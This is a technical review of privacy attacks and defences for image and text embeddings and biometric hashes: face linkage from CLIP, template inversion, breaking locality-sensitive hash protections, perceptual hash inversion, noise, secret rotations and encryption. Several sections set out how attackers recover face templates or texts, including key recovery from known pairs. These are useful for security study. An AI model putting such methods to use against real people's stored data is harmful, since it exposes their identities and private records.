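Many companies use general encoders, such as CLIP, to search photographs or find duplicates. These encoders are not trained to recognise people, but their embeddings might still make it possible. In *From Measurement to Mitigation* (April 2026), George, Yeh and colleagues tested CLIP, two encoders trained on images without captions (DINOv2 and DINOv3), and SSCD, which detects copied images. The researchers work for Persona, an identity-verification company, and say that businesses want encoders that can catch fraud without counting as biometric technology.

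Their main test is a form of linkage. The attacker has labelled photographs of 320 people and trains a linear map that brings embeddings of the same person together. The attacker then uses it on pairs of photographs of 80 new people and accepts those above a similarity threshold, chosen so that only one pair of strangers in 10,000 should pass. The table shows the share of same-person pairs that the attacker accepted, with 16 training photographs per person, before and after the defence described below:

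| Encoder | CelebA, before | CelebA, after | VGGFace2, before | VGGFace2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 19.8% | 13.0% | 14.1% | 2.3% |
| SSCD | 9.8% | 4.4% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| DINOv3 | 6.8% | 2.8% | 5.6% | 0.5% |
| DINOv2 | 5.7% | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| ArcFace, for comparison | 94.0% | – | 79.6% | – |

General encoders leak far less identity than a face recogniser does, but George and colleagues' description of the leak as "minimal" is hard to accept for CLIP. A search for one person among a million strangers' photographs at this threshold would return about a fifth of that person's other photographs, along with about 100 false matches. Replacing the linear map with a small neural network raised CLIP's figure on CelebA from 19.8% to 26.9%.

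The exact percentages are unreliable. The CelebA test used only about 6,400 pairs of different people, too few to confirm a false-accept rate of 1 in 10,000. A second table in the paper gives 7.3% instead of 19.8% for CLIP in apparently the same setting. CLIP still leaks the most in both tables.

George and colleagues also ran four template inversion attacks. Other recognisers accepted the faces reconstructed from ArcFace templates 67% to 100% of the time, depending on the attack, but accepted those from the general encoders at most 9% of the time. Even the 9% may not indicate a leak, because the acceptance threshold was lenient and there was no baseline for unrelated faces. However, one of the four attacks used a decoder built for face recognition embeddings, so its failure on CLIP is weak evidence that CLIP resists inversion. George and colleagues caution that failed attacks do not prove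 privacy.

These tests concern only the face. CLIP matches images with captions, so anyone with a stolen CLIP embedding can check which phrases, such as "a hospital ward", come closest to it. Dai and colleagues used CLIP this way to describe noses and mouths. George and colleagues found that background can outweigh the face in these encoders, so photographs taken in the same room might be easier to link than photographs of the same person.

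### Removing the identity directions

Their defence deletes the part of the embedding that varies most from person to person. It has four steps:

1. Average the embeddings of each person's photographs, which mostly cancels differences in lighting and pose.
2. Subtract the average over all the people, to see how each person differs from the rest.
3. Find the directions along which these differences are largest.
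4. Remove those directions from every embedding, and rescale what is left to length 1.

Suppose embeddings have three numbers, and two people's average embeddings are (0.6, 0.5, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.5, 0.2). These differ only in the first number, so the method sets it to zero. A photograph with the embedding (0.6, 0.3, 0.4) becomes (0, 0.3, 0.4), then (0, 0.6, 0.8) after rescaling.

In the real test, the method removed 192 of CLIP's 512 directions. CLIP and the DINO encoders kept at least 93% of their accuracy at recognising everyday objects. SSCD lost about 15% of its accuracy on that task but kept 95% of its ability to rank the right copy first. The projection also worked reasonably well on a dataset it was not fitted to, so a company would not have to collect labelled faces for every new database.

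After the defence, the linear attacker still linked 13% of CLIP's same-person pairs on CelebA, where chance at this threshold is 0.01%. According to the paper's abstract, however, the method brings linear leakage close to chance. The neural network linked only 0.5% after the defence, although it had been the stronger attack before. An attacker would use the linear method, so the 13% figure matters more. Removing the directions had no consistent effect on template inversion, which had hardly worked even before the defence.

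### Hashing templates with LSH

Another approach is to store only a locality-sensitive hash of the template. The hash uses random numbers specific to the user, so a user whose hash leaks can get a new one. BioHashing, the oldest of these schemes, uses SimHash. A later scheme, Index-of-Max hashing, compares the template with a group of random vectors, records which vector fits best, and repeats this with new groups. *Ranking Based Locality Sensitive Hashing Enabled Cancelable Biometrics* (2017), which introduced the scheme, argued that it "can strongly protect the biometric data from being inverted".

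The system needs the random vectors at every login, so a thief may get them too. Suppose the template is (0.6, 0.8) and the vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1). Multiplying matching numbers and adding the products gives scores of 0.6, 0.8 and −0.2, so the system stores "2", the position of the highest score. A thief who sees the 2 knows that the second score was at least as large as the other two. The template's second number must therefore be at least as large as both its first number and half its first number, which rules out more than half of the possible directions.

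Paik, Kim and Seo's *Security Analysis on Locality-Sensitive Hashing-based Biometric Template Protection Schemes* (2023) showed that many such schemes reduce to lists of inequalities like these, which standard numerical methods can solve. In their tests, Index-of-Max hashing recorded 300 winners from groups of 16 vectors, and each winner beat 15 others, which gives 4,500 inequalities. Face templates often have 512 numbers, so thousands of inequalities rule out most wrong answers. The attack on FLoC also solved inequalities, but it had so few that most of its solutions were wrong.

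Paik and colleagues then fed the recovered templates into existing face reconstruction methods. When the system had enrolled a different photograph of the same person, it accepted the reconstructed faces only 0.3 to 1.4 percentage points less often than the unprotected system accepted genuine ones. Earlier attacks fell short by 20 to 84 points. One of these came from *A Cryptanalysis of Two Cancelable Biometric Schemes based on Index-of-Max Hashing* (Atighehchi, Ghammam and colleagues, 2019), which had already contradicted the scheme's security claims. When Paik and colleagues reran the attack, it found no solution in nearly half of the attempts.

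Lai, Jin and colleagues (2021) proposed a repaired version of BioHashing in *Efficient Known-Sample Attack for Distance-Preserving Hashing Biometric Template Protection Schemes*, but the 2023 attack broke that too. A later article, *On the Reversibility of Locality-Sensitive Hashing-Based Biometric Template Protections*, defines a whole class of vulnerable schemes, including some that nobody had attacked before. Faces recovered in that study were good enough to impersonate people on commercial services. Longer codes leak more, as with MinHash signatures. *On the Risk of Cancelable Biometrics* (2019) found that attacks on BioHashing succeeded more often as the code grew.

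Attackers may not need the stored code. *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* (2026) describes an attack that recovers a template almost perfectly from the system's yes-or-no answers, even if the system keeps the template encrypted while comparing it. The accepted embeddings form a region around the template, so an attacker who finds enough points on the region's edge can work out the template at its centre. *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?* (2026) cut the number of attempts by over 80% by using a diffusion model of faces. A strict limit on failed logins would presumably make both attacks much harder.

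### Perceptual hashes of photographs

PhotoDNA and Facebook's PDQ are perceptual hashes that use fixed formulas. Apple's NeuralHash, also a perceptual hash, combines the two kinds of code compared here. A neural network computes an embedding of the photograph, and a locality-sensitive hash then reduces it to 96 bits, as *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021) describes.

Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues tried to invert four of these hashes in *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024). They drew each hash as a small grid of pixels and trained a GAN to reconstruct the photograph from it. Training used only 1,000 celebrity portraits and took about 86 hours on a graphics card from 2015. The reconstructions often showed the right hair colour, hair length and face shape, and some of the background.

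To score the results, they hashed each reconstruction and its original and counted the matching bits. The table shows the averages for two of the hashes they used for scoring:

| Hash inverted | Length in bits | Match, scored with aHash | Match, scored with PDQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA | 1,152 | 87.0% | 61.3% |
| PDQ | 256 | 65.6% | 54.8% |
| NeuralHash | 96 | 71.4% | 53.2% |
| aHash, a simple brightness hash | 64 | 96.4% | 57.7% |

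Two unrelated PDQ hashes agree on about half of their bits by chance, so Hawkes and colleagues are wrong to argue that even a 50% match means the attack recovered half of the image's features. Relative to chance, the attacks recovered only a little. The aHash scores are higher, but unrelated portraits probably also match well under aHash, since most have a bright face in the middle. The 96.4% score is circular because it uses aHash to evaluate the aHash attack. A fair baseline would be the score of a random celebrity portrait, which the paper doesn't include.

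PhotoDNA, the longest hash, gave the best reconstructions, and Athalye's earlier program had also recovered rough faces from it. A short hash can still reveal what kind of picture it came from. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) reports that earlier studies could identify the type of object in a photograph from its NeuralHash, while another study found that PhotoDNA resisted this attack. Hawkes and colleagues report that the attack on NeuralHash classified up to 52% of hashes correctly in certain categories. PhotoDNA may have resisted because it mainly records where a picture is light and dark, while NeuralHash mainly records what the picture shows.

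Hawkes and colleagues are mainly concerned about Take It Down, a service of the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). It helps people remove intimate images taken of them when they were under 18. The user's device computes a PDQ hash, and only the hash goes to the service and its partner platforms. The site told users that images "cannot be reverse engineered or created from the hash values". The researchers wrote to NCMEC twice in 2023 to dispute this and got no reply. They tested only celebrity portraits, so it is unknown how much a hash of a different kind of photograph would reveal. Guess confirmation is a more certain risk, since anyone who has the photograph and the list of hashes can check whether someone reported it.

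Hawkes and colleagues recommend private set intersection, so that platforms would learn only which of their own files match. Apple planned to use such a protocol with NeuralHash to check photos being uploaded to iCloud against known images of child sexual abuse. It announced the plan in August 2021, abandoned it after strong criticism from privacy groups, and explained in August 2023 that it could not build the system "without ultimately imperiling the security and privacy of our users". Critics worried less about inversion than about a government pressuring Apple or NCMEC to add other images to the list. A protocol that hides the hashes would make such additions harder to notice.

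## Protections for stored embeddings and how they fare under attack

An operator can protect stored embeddings by adding noise, rounding them or applying a secret rotation. The altered vectors remain searchable, so a thief can still measure some of the similarities between them. Encryption and fuzzy extractors hide the vectors. A thief can then learn much less without the key or, when a fuzzy extractor protects face embeddings, without a matching face, but search becomes slow or impossible.

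Many published tests of these protections use an attack built for unprotected vectors. Such an attack may fail only because protected vectors differ from the ones it was built for, so results against an attacker who knows about the protection are better evidence of whether it works.

### The noise that a privacy guarantee needs

The Gaussian mechanism makes an embedding differentially private by adding an independent random number to each coordinate. The usual formula for the size of the noise is

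$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $\Delta$ is the furthest the vector can move when one text replaces another. Embeddings usually have length 1, so $\Delta$ is 2, the distance between two that point in opposite directions. For $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, $\sigma$ is about 9.7. A typical coordinate of a 768-number embedding is only about 0.04, and the noise as a whole is $9.7 \times \sqrt{768}$, or some 270 times as long as the vector.

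Kurilenko (2026), in *SHARD*, measured how such noise affects search, setting the noise level with an exact calculation that requires slightly less of it. Search quality, scored from 0 to 1 by how well the top ten results match the relevant documents, was between 0.30 and 0.73 without noise. Kurilenko also tested a linkage attack, in which the attacker had clean embeddings of up to 5,000 documents and tried to identify which document each noisy vector came from.

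| $\varepsilon$ | Noise per coordinate | Length of the noise in 768 dimensions | Search quality | Vectors linked to the right document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.45 | 234 | at most 0.011 | about 0% |
| 512 | 0.072 | 2.0 | 0.017–0.062 | 96–99.5% |
| 32,768 | 0.008 | 0.22 | 0.297–0.675 | at least 99.5% |

Noise ruins search at levels far too low to prevent linkage. This is probably because search has to rank documents whose similarities to a query differ only slightly, while a thief can link a noisy vector to its original as long as it resembles that original more than it resembles thousands of unrelated ones.

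In practice, people who add noise use far less of it. Adding noise of 0.01 per coordinate to a 768-number vector shifts it by about 0.28 times its length and leaves a cosine similarity of about 0.96 to the original. By Kurilenko's equation, this corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of about 21,000, which is too large to give a useful privacy guarantee.

Small amounts of noise still disrupt vec2text. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*, attacked GTR-base embeddings of scientific abstracts cut to 32 tokens:

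| Noise per coordinate | Search quality | ROUGE-L of the reconstructions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.243 | 88 |
| 0.001 | 0.242 | 74 |
| 0.01 | 0.230 | 25 |
| 0.02 | 0.206 | 16 |

On these figures, noise of 0.01 seems to protect embeddings well with little loss of usefulness, at least against attack models trained only on clean embeddings. An attacker who expected noise could train the models on noisy embeddings.

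Zero2Text needs no such training. Kim and colleagues tested it on medical texts embedded with text-embedding-3-small, using two kinds of noise that meet a weaker version of differential privacy, whose guarantee fades as two embeddings get further apart. Without noise, the attack's ROUGE-L was 25.6. With Laplace noise, whose average length is the number of dimensions divided by $\varepsilon$, it fell to 22.9 when the noise was as long as the embedding vector, 19.3 when it was twice as long, and 13.8 when it was four times as long. The other kind of noise gave almost the same results.

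Kim and colleagues stress that 13.8 is about what ALGEN scored without noise. But Zero2Text scores 9.7 even when its target is pure noise, so the heaviest noise setting removed about three quarters of the leak above that baseline. Kim and colleagues did not measure search quality. Such noise would presumably ruin it, since Kurilenko's search had already failed with noise twice as long as the vector.

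### Secret scaling and rotation

Another protection transforms every vector with a secret key. The simplest version multiplies all the vectors by a secret number, which doesn't change how they rank against a query. Feng and colleagues point out that a thief can undo this by rescaling each vector to length 1. For example, a secret factor of 5 turns (0.6, 0.8) into (3, 4), and dividing (3, 4) by its length, 5, gives back the original.

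A secret rotation is harder to undo. It turns all the vectors about the origin by the same amount, which changes each coordinate but preserves every similarity, so search works as well as before. An inverter trained for the public encoder then can't decode the rotated vectors properly. *Ghost Vectors* (Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues, 2026) reports that rotation cut vec2text's ROUGE-L from 20.7 to 7.3, about the score for random vectors. When the thief also had the key, the score returned to 21.5. The system has to keep the key somewhere because it must rotate each new query in the same way.

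A thief who knows the text behind some of the stolen vectors can work out the key. The thief embeds the known texts with the public encoder and finds the rotation that best maps the results onto the stolen vectors. This is ALGEN's least-squares fit, restricted to rotations, and a computer can solve it exactly almost instantly. Kurilenko tried it on embeddings reduced to 192 numbers, first matching vectors to 10,000 documents and then looking up paragraphs in a reference collection of 100,500 that included the stolen ones:

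| Known pairs | Cosine similarity of recovered vectors to the true ones | Right document ranked first | Right paragraph ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.5% | 0% |
| 50 | 0.38 | 72% | 54% |
| 100 | 0.62 | 100% | 99.8% |
| 192 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |

Exact recovery takes about as many pairs as the vector has numbers, but matching works with far fewer. Pairs may not be hard to get, because a company's database often contains public documents, and an attacker who can send the company emails or upload files can plant known texts before stealing the vectors.

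An attacker may be able to recover the rotation without any pairs. Dar's mini-vec2vec found a near-rotation between two different encoders by comparing the similarities within each set of vectors. A secret rotation of a known encoder should be easier to find, because it preserves those similarities exactly. This is an inference, as Kurilenko did not test such attacks. The attacker would need tens of thousands of stolen vectors and public text on similar subjects.

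*SHARD* is designed to limit the damage from known pairs. It leaves the first part of each vector without a secret rotation, and uses this part for a rough search and to sort the documents into groups. It then rotates the rest of the vector with a different key for each group. Search quality stayed within 0.009 of the unprotected system. An attacker needed 32 known pairs to match over 90% of the vectors with a single key, and 8,192 pairs with 256 groups. But the 8,192 pairs were spread at random across the groups, and about 35 pairs from one group were enough to attack that group.

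The rotations also failed to prevent linkage. Kurilenko compared two copies of a database that used fresh keys and shared only some documents. Matching on the unrotated part of the vectors linked over 99.9% of the shared documents, as did matching on the length of the rotated part, which no rotation can change. Kurilenko does not claim that the scheme is cryptographically private.

Researchers have proposed related transformations for other settings. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) rotates the internal vectors that a language model computes, so that the server running the model cannot look up the user's words directly. The paper acknowledges that an attacker might still recover the rotation and then look up the words. *Transform Before You Query* (2025) protects search queries by having the user learn a map from their own encoder to the server's. This cut vec2text's ROUGE-L from 77 to between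 18 and 22 and reduced the share of relevant documents found by about 1%. The test used an ordinary vec2text attack, so it doesn't show how the method would fare against an attacker who fits a correction from known pairs.

### Rounding and truncation

Databases often round embeddings to save space, but this probably does little to prevent inversion. If a vector's 768 numbers lie between −0.15 and 0.15, storing each in 8 bits causes a typical error of about 0.0003. That is less than a third of the smallest noise that Feng and colleagues tried, and vec2text still scored 74 at that noise level.

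Product quantisation is much coarser. It cuts each vector into short pieces and replaces each piece with the number of the closest entry in a shared table. Kurilenko reduced vectors of 192 numbers from 768 bytes to 48 bytes each. The compressed vectors still had an average similarity of 0.95 to the originals and preserved 67% of each document's ten nearest neighbours. At 24 bytes, these figures fell to 0.84 and 38%. Product quantisation seems to be a partial obstacle to attacks, and it also makes search less accurate.

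Truncation keeps only some of an embedding's numbers. Kurilenko ran vec2text on GTR-base vectors reduced to the directions in which the documents vary most, and scored the overlap between the recovered and original words from 0 to 100. The score fell from about 67 with the full vectors to 54 with half the directions and 33 with a quarter. The test used only 12 news texts per setting. The attack had not been trained on truncated vectors, and one that had would probably do better. In search tests with two other encoders, keeping half the directions lowered quality by up to 0.053.

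### Training sensitive information out

A developer can also train a network to filter embeddings before storing them. *Eguard*, by Liu, Yao and colleagues, uses a 24-layer network for this. Its training penalises any information the new embedding shares with the original text, as estimated by a second network, and rewards accuracy at a chosen task, such as judging whether a film review is positive.

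In the reported results for T5 embeddings of film reviews, the attack's score for recovered words fell from 94% to 5%, while accuracy at judging the reviews fell only from 94.3% to 93.8%. Finding matching questions, a simple form of search, was also almost unaffected. On OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the attack's score also fell from 94% to 5%.

The 5% is suspiciously low. A decoder that ignored the embedding and wrote typical film reviews would probably get more than 5% of the words right, since almost every review contains words such as "the" and "film". Li and colleagues' GPT-2 baseline got 23% on chat messages without an embedding, although it had some context. A score below the level of guessing suggests that the decoder failed because the filtered vectors differed from its training data, and that it would improve if the attacker retrained it on them.

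Liu and colleagues say their method withstands attackers who adapt to it, but the only tests in the conference paper were swapping in other decoders and perturbing the vectors. The filtered embeddings still reveal whatever the chosen task requires. If a clinic keeps them accurate for sorting patients by illness, a thief can use them to sort patients by illness too.

Training encoders to resist inversion has worked less well for faces. Prabhakar and colleagues report that recent attacks still re-identified at least 30% of users when the encoder had this training and kept an accuracy of at least 80%. George and colleagues used a linear method to remove identity from image embeddings, but some identity information remained.

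### Storing questions instead of documents

Feng and colleagues' system, SHAQ, stores embeddings of questions and search phrases instead of an embedding of the document itself. A language model writes ten different ones that the document would answer. SHAQ stores their embeddings in shuffled order, with a list matching each one to its document. A search finds the document if the user's query is close to one of the ten.

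Across ten test collections, search quality changed by between −0.075 and +0.038. The protection requires ten times as many vectors and running a language model on every document. Against ordinary vec2text, the ROUGE-1 score, which measures the share of words recovered, averaged 27 out of 100, compared with 69 to 98 for unprotected documents.

They also tested an informed attacker, who takes one stolen vector, finds the nine most similar, reconstructs all ten questions and asks a language model to write the document behind them. This raised the average to 34, and to 45 on the worst collection. The attacker had to guess which vectors belonged together, but one who also stole the list connecting questions to documents would know. The ten questions for each document together contained between 48% and 80% of its words.

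Word overlap may also be the wrong measure, because the method hides a document's wording better than its facts. One of the generated questions for a cancer study was "Does TSPAN7 overexpression reduce tumor burden in multiple myeloma?" It shares few words with the study's abstract but reveals the gene and the disease. A similar question about a patient's file could reveal the diagnosis.

### Fuzzy extractors for face templates

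Face login requires only a yes-or-no answer, so the system does not need to store a searchable vector. It can instead use a fuzzy extractor, which stores a cryptographic hash and a helper value that corrects small differences between photographs.

Suppose a face embedding is the single number 47, and the scheme rounds to multiples of 10. The nearest multiple is 50, so the system stores the offset, 3, and a hash of 47. At the next login, the same person's photograph gives 45. The system adds 3 to get 48, rounds to 50 and subtracts 3, which gives 47 again, so the hashes match. If a stranger's photograph gives 61, the same steps produce 57, so the hashes differ and the login fails.

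The hash reveals almost nothing, but the offset reveals that the stored number ends in 7. Real schemes round groups of 8 or 24 coordinates to points on a grid called a lattice, and they leak the same kind of information about hundreds of coordinates. Prabhakar and colleagues trained an attack, PIPE, on public photographs and their stored values. It succeeded over 60% of the time against earlier schemes, compared with 0.8% for one previous attack. Shifting the offset by a random lattice point did not help, just as adding a multiple of 10 to the offset would not hide the final 7.

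A different scheme, which uses a new random lattice for each enrolment, failed when a person enrolled twice. The two stored records were enough to recover the embedding exactly for all 1,000 test images. Usability is also a problem. The security claim for Facial-FE, an earlier scheme, applies to a setting that would reject the right person 70% of the time.

Prabhakar and colleagues propose a replacement, Snapper-FE, which resisted every attack they tried. Its security proof assumes that face embeddings are hard enough to guess. A thief with a stolen record and photographs of the likely users could still use the login procedure to test each photograph against the record, just as one can test guesses against a stolen password hash. No fuzzy extractor can prevent this, because the record must contain everything needed to check a face.

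### Encrypted vectors and encrypted search

Ordinary encryption protects a stolen database unless the thief also gets the key. It is especially useful for deleted data. Chakraborttii and colleagues found that common vector databases only mark deleted records as deleted and leave their embeddings on disk. They recovered all 500 deleted vectors from ChromaDB's files and inverted them with vec2text. When they encrypted the vectors and destroyed the key, they recovered nothing. But the database's ordinary delete command can leave traces of the key on disk, so the operator has to overwrite the key or keep it in separate hardware.

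Ordinary encryption does not protect embeddings during search, because the server must decrypt the vectors to compare them. Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers instead. A toy version hides a number by adding a random multiple of a secret key, say 101. A user with the query (3, 4) sends 710, which is 3 + 7 × 101, and 1,216, which is 4 + 12 × 101. The server holds the document vector (2, 5) and calculates 2 × 710 + 5 × 1,216 = 7,500. The user divides this by 101 and keeps the remainder, 26, which is the similarity, 2 × 3 + 5 × 4. The server does not learn the query or the result.

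Kurilenko used a real scheme of this type, CKKS, to compare a query with 128 candidate documents. In 315 runs at various sizes, the encryption never changed the top result. The largest comparisons took about 2.5 seconds on one workstation, not counting network delays, and required sending 10 megabytes to the server and 30 back. Packing several parts of the query together cut the upload to between 1.3 and 2.7 megabytes but raised the time to about 3 seconds.

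This protects the query and the scores, but not the documents, whose vectors the server holds unencrypted, protected only by the secret rotations. The 128 documents the user considered are also visible to the server. Hiding the documents as well would require multiplying two encrypted vectors for each comparison, which Kurilenko considers too much computation for a search over a million documents.

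## Where the comparison with MinHash holds and where it fails

Any code that lets people search by similarity also lets a thief measure similarities, so MinHash signatures and embeddings both leak some information. Any other leakage depends on how the particular code works.

### What a similarity score reveals

Suppose someone can measure the exact Jaccard similarity between a secret set $A$ and any other set. To learn whether an element $x$ belongs to $A$, they compare $A$ with the set that contains only $x$. If $x$ is in $A$, the two sets share one element out of $|A|$, and otherwise they share none:

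$$J(A,\{x\}) = \begin{cases} 1/|A| & \text{if } x \in A \\ 0 & \text{if } x \notin A \end{cases}$$

An exact similarity test is therefore also a membership test. Repeating it for every possible element recovers the whole set.

A MinHash signature gives only an estimate of the similarity. If $A$ has 1,000 elements including $x$, its true similarity to $\{x\}$ is 0.001, and 200 hash functions produce at least one match only 18% of the time. The chance of confirming that a vehicle was among 1,000 that passed a checkpoint is the same, because the signature of $\{x\}$ is the vehicle's list of hashes. The attack by Turati and colleagues thus contains this membership test. It also rules out absent vehicles by checking which of two hash values is lower, information that a similarity score lacks.

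### Locating a vector from its distances

For vectors, exact distances to a few known points are enough. Let $q$ be a secret vector of $d$ numbers, let $p_0, \dots, p_d$ be known points, and let $r_i$ be the distance from $q$ to $p_i$. Then

$$|q|^2 - 2\,p_i \cdot q + |p_i|^2 = r_i^2$$

The unknown $|q|^2$ is the same in every equation, so subtracting the equation for $p_0$ removes it:

$$2\,(p_i - p_0) \cdot q = |p_i|^2 - |p_0|^2 - r_i^2 + r_0^2$$

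This leaves $d$ linear equations for $d$ unknowns. They have exactly one solution if the points are in general position, which in two dimensions means the three points do not lie on one line. For example, suppose the points are (0,0), (4,0) and (0,2), and their squared distances from $q$ are 10, 18 and 2. The equations are $8x = 16 - 18 + 10$ and $4y = 4 - 2 + 10$, so $q$ is (1,3).

Cosine similarities work just as well as distances. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is $2 - 2\cos\theta$, so the two measures rank pairs identically, as *ScoreShield* (2026) points out for face recognition. An attacker who knows what typical vectors look like needs fewer comparisons. *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?* picks comparison vectors along the directions in which face templates vary most, which gives the best approximation for a limited number of queries.

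Riazi, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Sub-Linear Privacy-Preserving Near-Neighbor Search with Untrusted Server on Large-Scale Datasets*, used the distance argument to attack SimHash. Their attacker doesn't know the random planes but can obtain the SimHash of invented records. The attacker estimates each invented record's distance to the target from the share of matching bits in their hashes, and can locate the target with enough of these distances. They tested this on 5,700 medical records with 186 features each, inferring facts such as whether a patient had cancer. The error was well below that of random guessing, even though each hash had only 32 bits. But random guessing is a weak baseline, since an attacker could guess the most common value of each feature.

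An attacker can use known records instead of invented ones. *Breaching Euclidean Distance-Preserving Data Perturbation Using Few Known Inputs* (Giannella, Liu and Kargupta, 2009) describes an attack on tables whose owner has disguised the records with a secret transformation that preserves all distances. The attacker knows a few original records, perhaps their own and some friends', but not which released rows correspond to them. The distances between rows help the attacker match them to the known records. In a table with 16 columns, an attacker with four known records could estimate an unknown one to within 7% with probability above 0.8.

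### From the vector to the text

In these two cases, recovering the vector revealed the record, because each number in it was a fact such as an age or a medicine. For a neural encoder, the distance argument shows only that an attacker can recover the embedding. Someone who has stolen the database already has the embeddings, so the argument matters mainly for services that keep embeddings private but return similarity scores.

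Such services exist in face recognition, and the attacker may not even need the same encoder. *Do Not Return Similarity* (2019) took distances from an encoder that outputs 512 numbers and solved the equations in the space of another encoder that outputs 128. *Breaking High Confidence* (2026) explains that different well-trained face encoders give nearly the same distances for the same pairs of faces. Each score therefore gives an equation with a small error, and the attacker can solve the equations for a vector and turn it into a face with an ordinary template inversion attack.

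Text is different because an embedding need not contain the words. Imagine an encoder that sorts texts into 20 topics and stores only the topic number. Its codes preserve coarse similarity, and anyone can use them to confirm that a text is about football. But all football texts have the same code, so no attack on the codes could tell them apart. Each code reveals at most $\log_2 20 \approx 4.3$ bits about its text.

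So anyone who can compute similarities can confirm guesses about an input, but only as precisely as the similarity separates different inputs. Real encoders must separate inputs much more finely than the 20-topic example does, because vec2text recovered whole sentences from embeddings.

A code can also limit who can confirm guesses, because a search system needs to recognise only close neighbours. Riazi and colleagues combined $k$ MinHash values into each bit of their code, so that two sets with Jaccard similarity $J$ agree on a bit with probability $(1 + J^k)/2$. With $k = 8$, sets with a similarity of 0.95 still agree on 83% of bits, but sets with a similarity of 0.75 agree on only 55%, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. An attacker whose guesses are all far from the truth therefore learns almost nothing from them. SAUL hides weak similarities in record linkage in much the same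 way. Riazi and colleagues acknowledge that any accurate search still leaks some information, because returning a close match reveals that the two records are alike.

### How much fits in a code

The table compares the size of several codes with the number of bits needed to write down the input exactly. It assumes a million possible vehicles, 5,000 possible films and a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, or 15 bits per token.

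| Code | Size in bits | Input | Bits needed for the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| MinHash signature, 200 values of 32 bits | 6,400 | 100 vehicles | about 1,470 |
| The same | 6,400 | 10,000 vehicles | about 80,800 |
| FLoC cohort number | under 20 | 27 films | about 238 |
| Embedding, 768 numbers of 32 bits | 24,576 | 32-token text | at most 480 |
| The same | 24,576 | 512-token text | at most 7,680 |

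The sizes fit the attack results. The signature has more than enough bits for the list of vehicles on a quiet road, and the attack finds most of them. At a busy checkpoint, the signature has enough bits for less than a tenth of the list. An embedding has 51 times the bits needed for a 32-token text, and enough for the 500-token chunks that retrieval systems store. If a database rounds each number to 8 bits, the embedding still has 6,144 bits, far more than the 32-token text needs.

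But a vector can have room for a text without containing it. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) measured how much one vector can hold, using the same method as *Memory Tokens*, which adjusts the vector until a language model reproduces a given text. With Llama-3.1-8B, this worked for up to 1,568 tokens of ordinary prose but only 792 tokens of random words. The vector supplied about the same amount of information in both cases, 4,900 and 4,500 bits, so the limit depends on how unpredictable the text is, not on its length.

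According to Kuratov and colleagues, systems trained to compress text for a language model usually store only about ten tokens per vector without loss. These systems don't adjust a vector to each text. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) also found that the limit depends on the model that reconstructs the text, and that vectors adjusted to each text do not seem to encode its meaning. Capacity can therefore rule out a full reconstruction, as it does for FLoC, but can't show that one is possible.

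### What a match proves

A MinHash signature stores the exact hashes of a few elements and drops the rest. If a vehicle never passed a checkpoint, the chance that one of its 200 hashes equals the stored minimum by accident is about 1 in 21 million. An encoder mixes all the words of a text into all the numbers of the embedding, so no single number shows that a particular word was present.

SimHash lies between the two. In the earlier example, Google, YouTube and Netflix had the same hash as Google and YouTube alone. The browser had computed totals of 0.98, −0.94, 0.61, 0.14 and 0.26, then kept only their signs. The totals for Google and YouTube alone are 0.52, −1.61, 0.41, 1.38 and 0.23. Anyone who saw the first set of totals could subtract the second and get exactly Netflix's list of random numbers. An embedding is more like the totals than the signs, because it keeps the mixed result at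 full precision. But an encoder does not simply add up its words, so an attacker can't undo the mixing by subtraction and has to train a model to do it approximately.

This affects how far an attacker can trust the result. The MinHash attack sorts possible visits into those that almost certainly happened, those that did not, and those it cannot determine. If vehicles travel independently, the signature gives no information about the undetermined visits. A vehicle whose hashes are all higher than the stored minimums would not have changed the signature, so the signature was equally likely with or without it, and no other attack on the signature could do better.

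A text decoder gives no such warning, because it fills the gaps with plausible words. An attacker who can query the encoder can check the decoded text by embedding it, but one who relies on a map between two encoders can't easily tell a recovered name from an invented one.

MinHash attacks also work equally well on any city's vehicles, because they follow from the MinHash formula. Attacks on neural encoders depend on their training data, and Jha and colleagues matched far fewer texts when they moved from Wikipedia passages to clinical notes. This drop is weak evidence that the embeddings are safe, since a better-trained attack might succeed. There is also no formula for how much an embedding of a given text reveals, whereas MinHash leakage can be calculated for a checkpoint with a given number of vehicles.

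MinHash codes and embeddings are most alike in their vulnerability to attacks that don't need to recover any content. Linkage works on both because similar inputs get similar codes, and an attacker can align two similarity graphs whether they come from encoded names or from embeddings.

### Does a text determine its embedding?

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that decoder-only transformers, the common type of language model that reads from left to right, almost never give two different texts the same internal vector at the last token.

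The proof treats the distance between the vectors of two texts as a function of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The parts of the model are smooth enough that this distance is either zero for all parameters or zero only on a set of parameters with zero volume, just as a polynomial is either zero everywhere or has finitely many roots. Nikolaou and colleagues ruled out the first case by constructing parameters that give the two texts different vectors. Randomly initialized parameters therefore fall outside the zero-volume set with probability 1, and Nikolaou and colleagues proved that ordinary training does not move the parameters into it. The result holds for all texts up to a given length together because there are finitely many of them.

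They also compared about 5 billion pairs of real texts and found no two with the same vector. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) cautions that the theorem assumes exact real numbers, while computers round. He found no collisions when he rounded the internal vectors to 8 bits, but found a few at 4 bits. The most similar texts also became harder to tell apart as they got longer.

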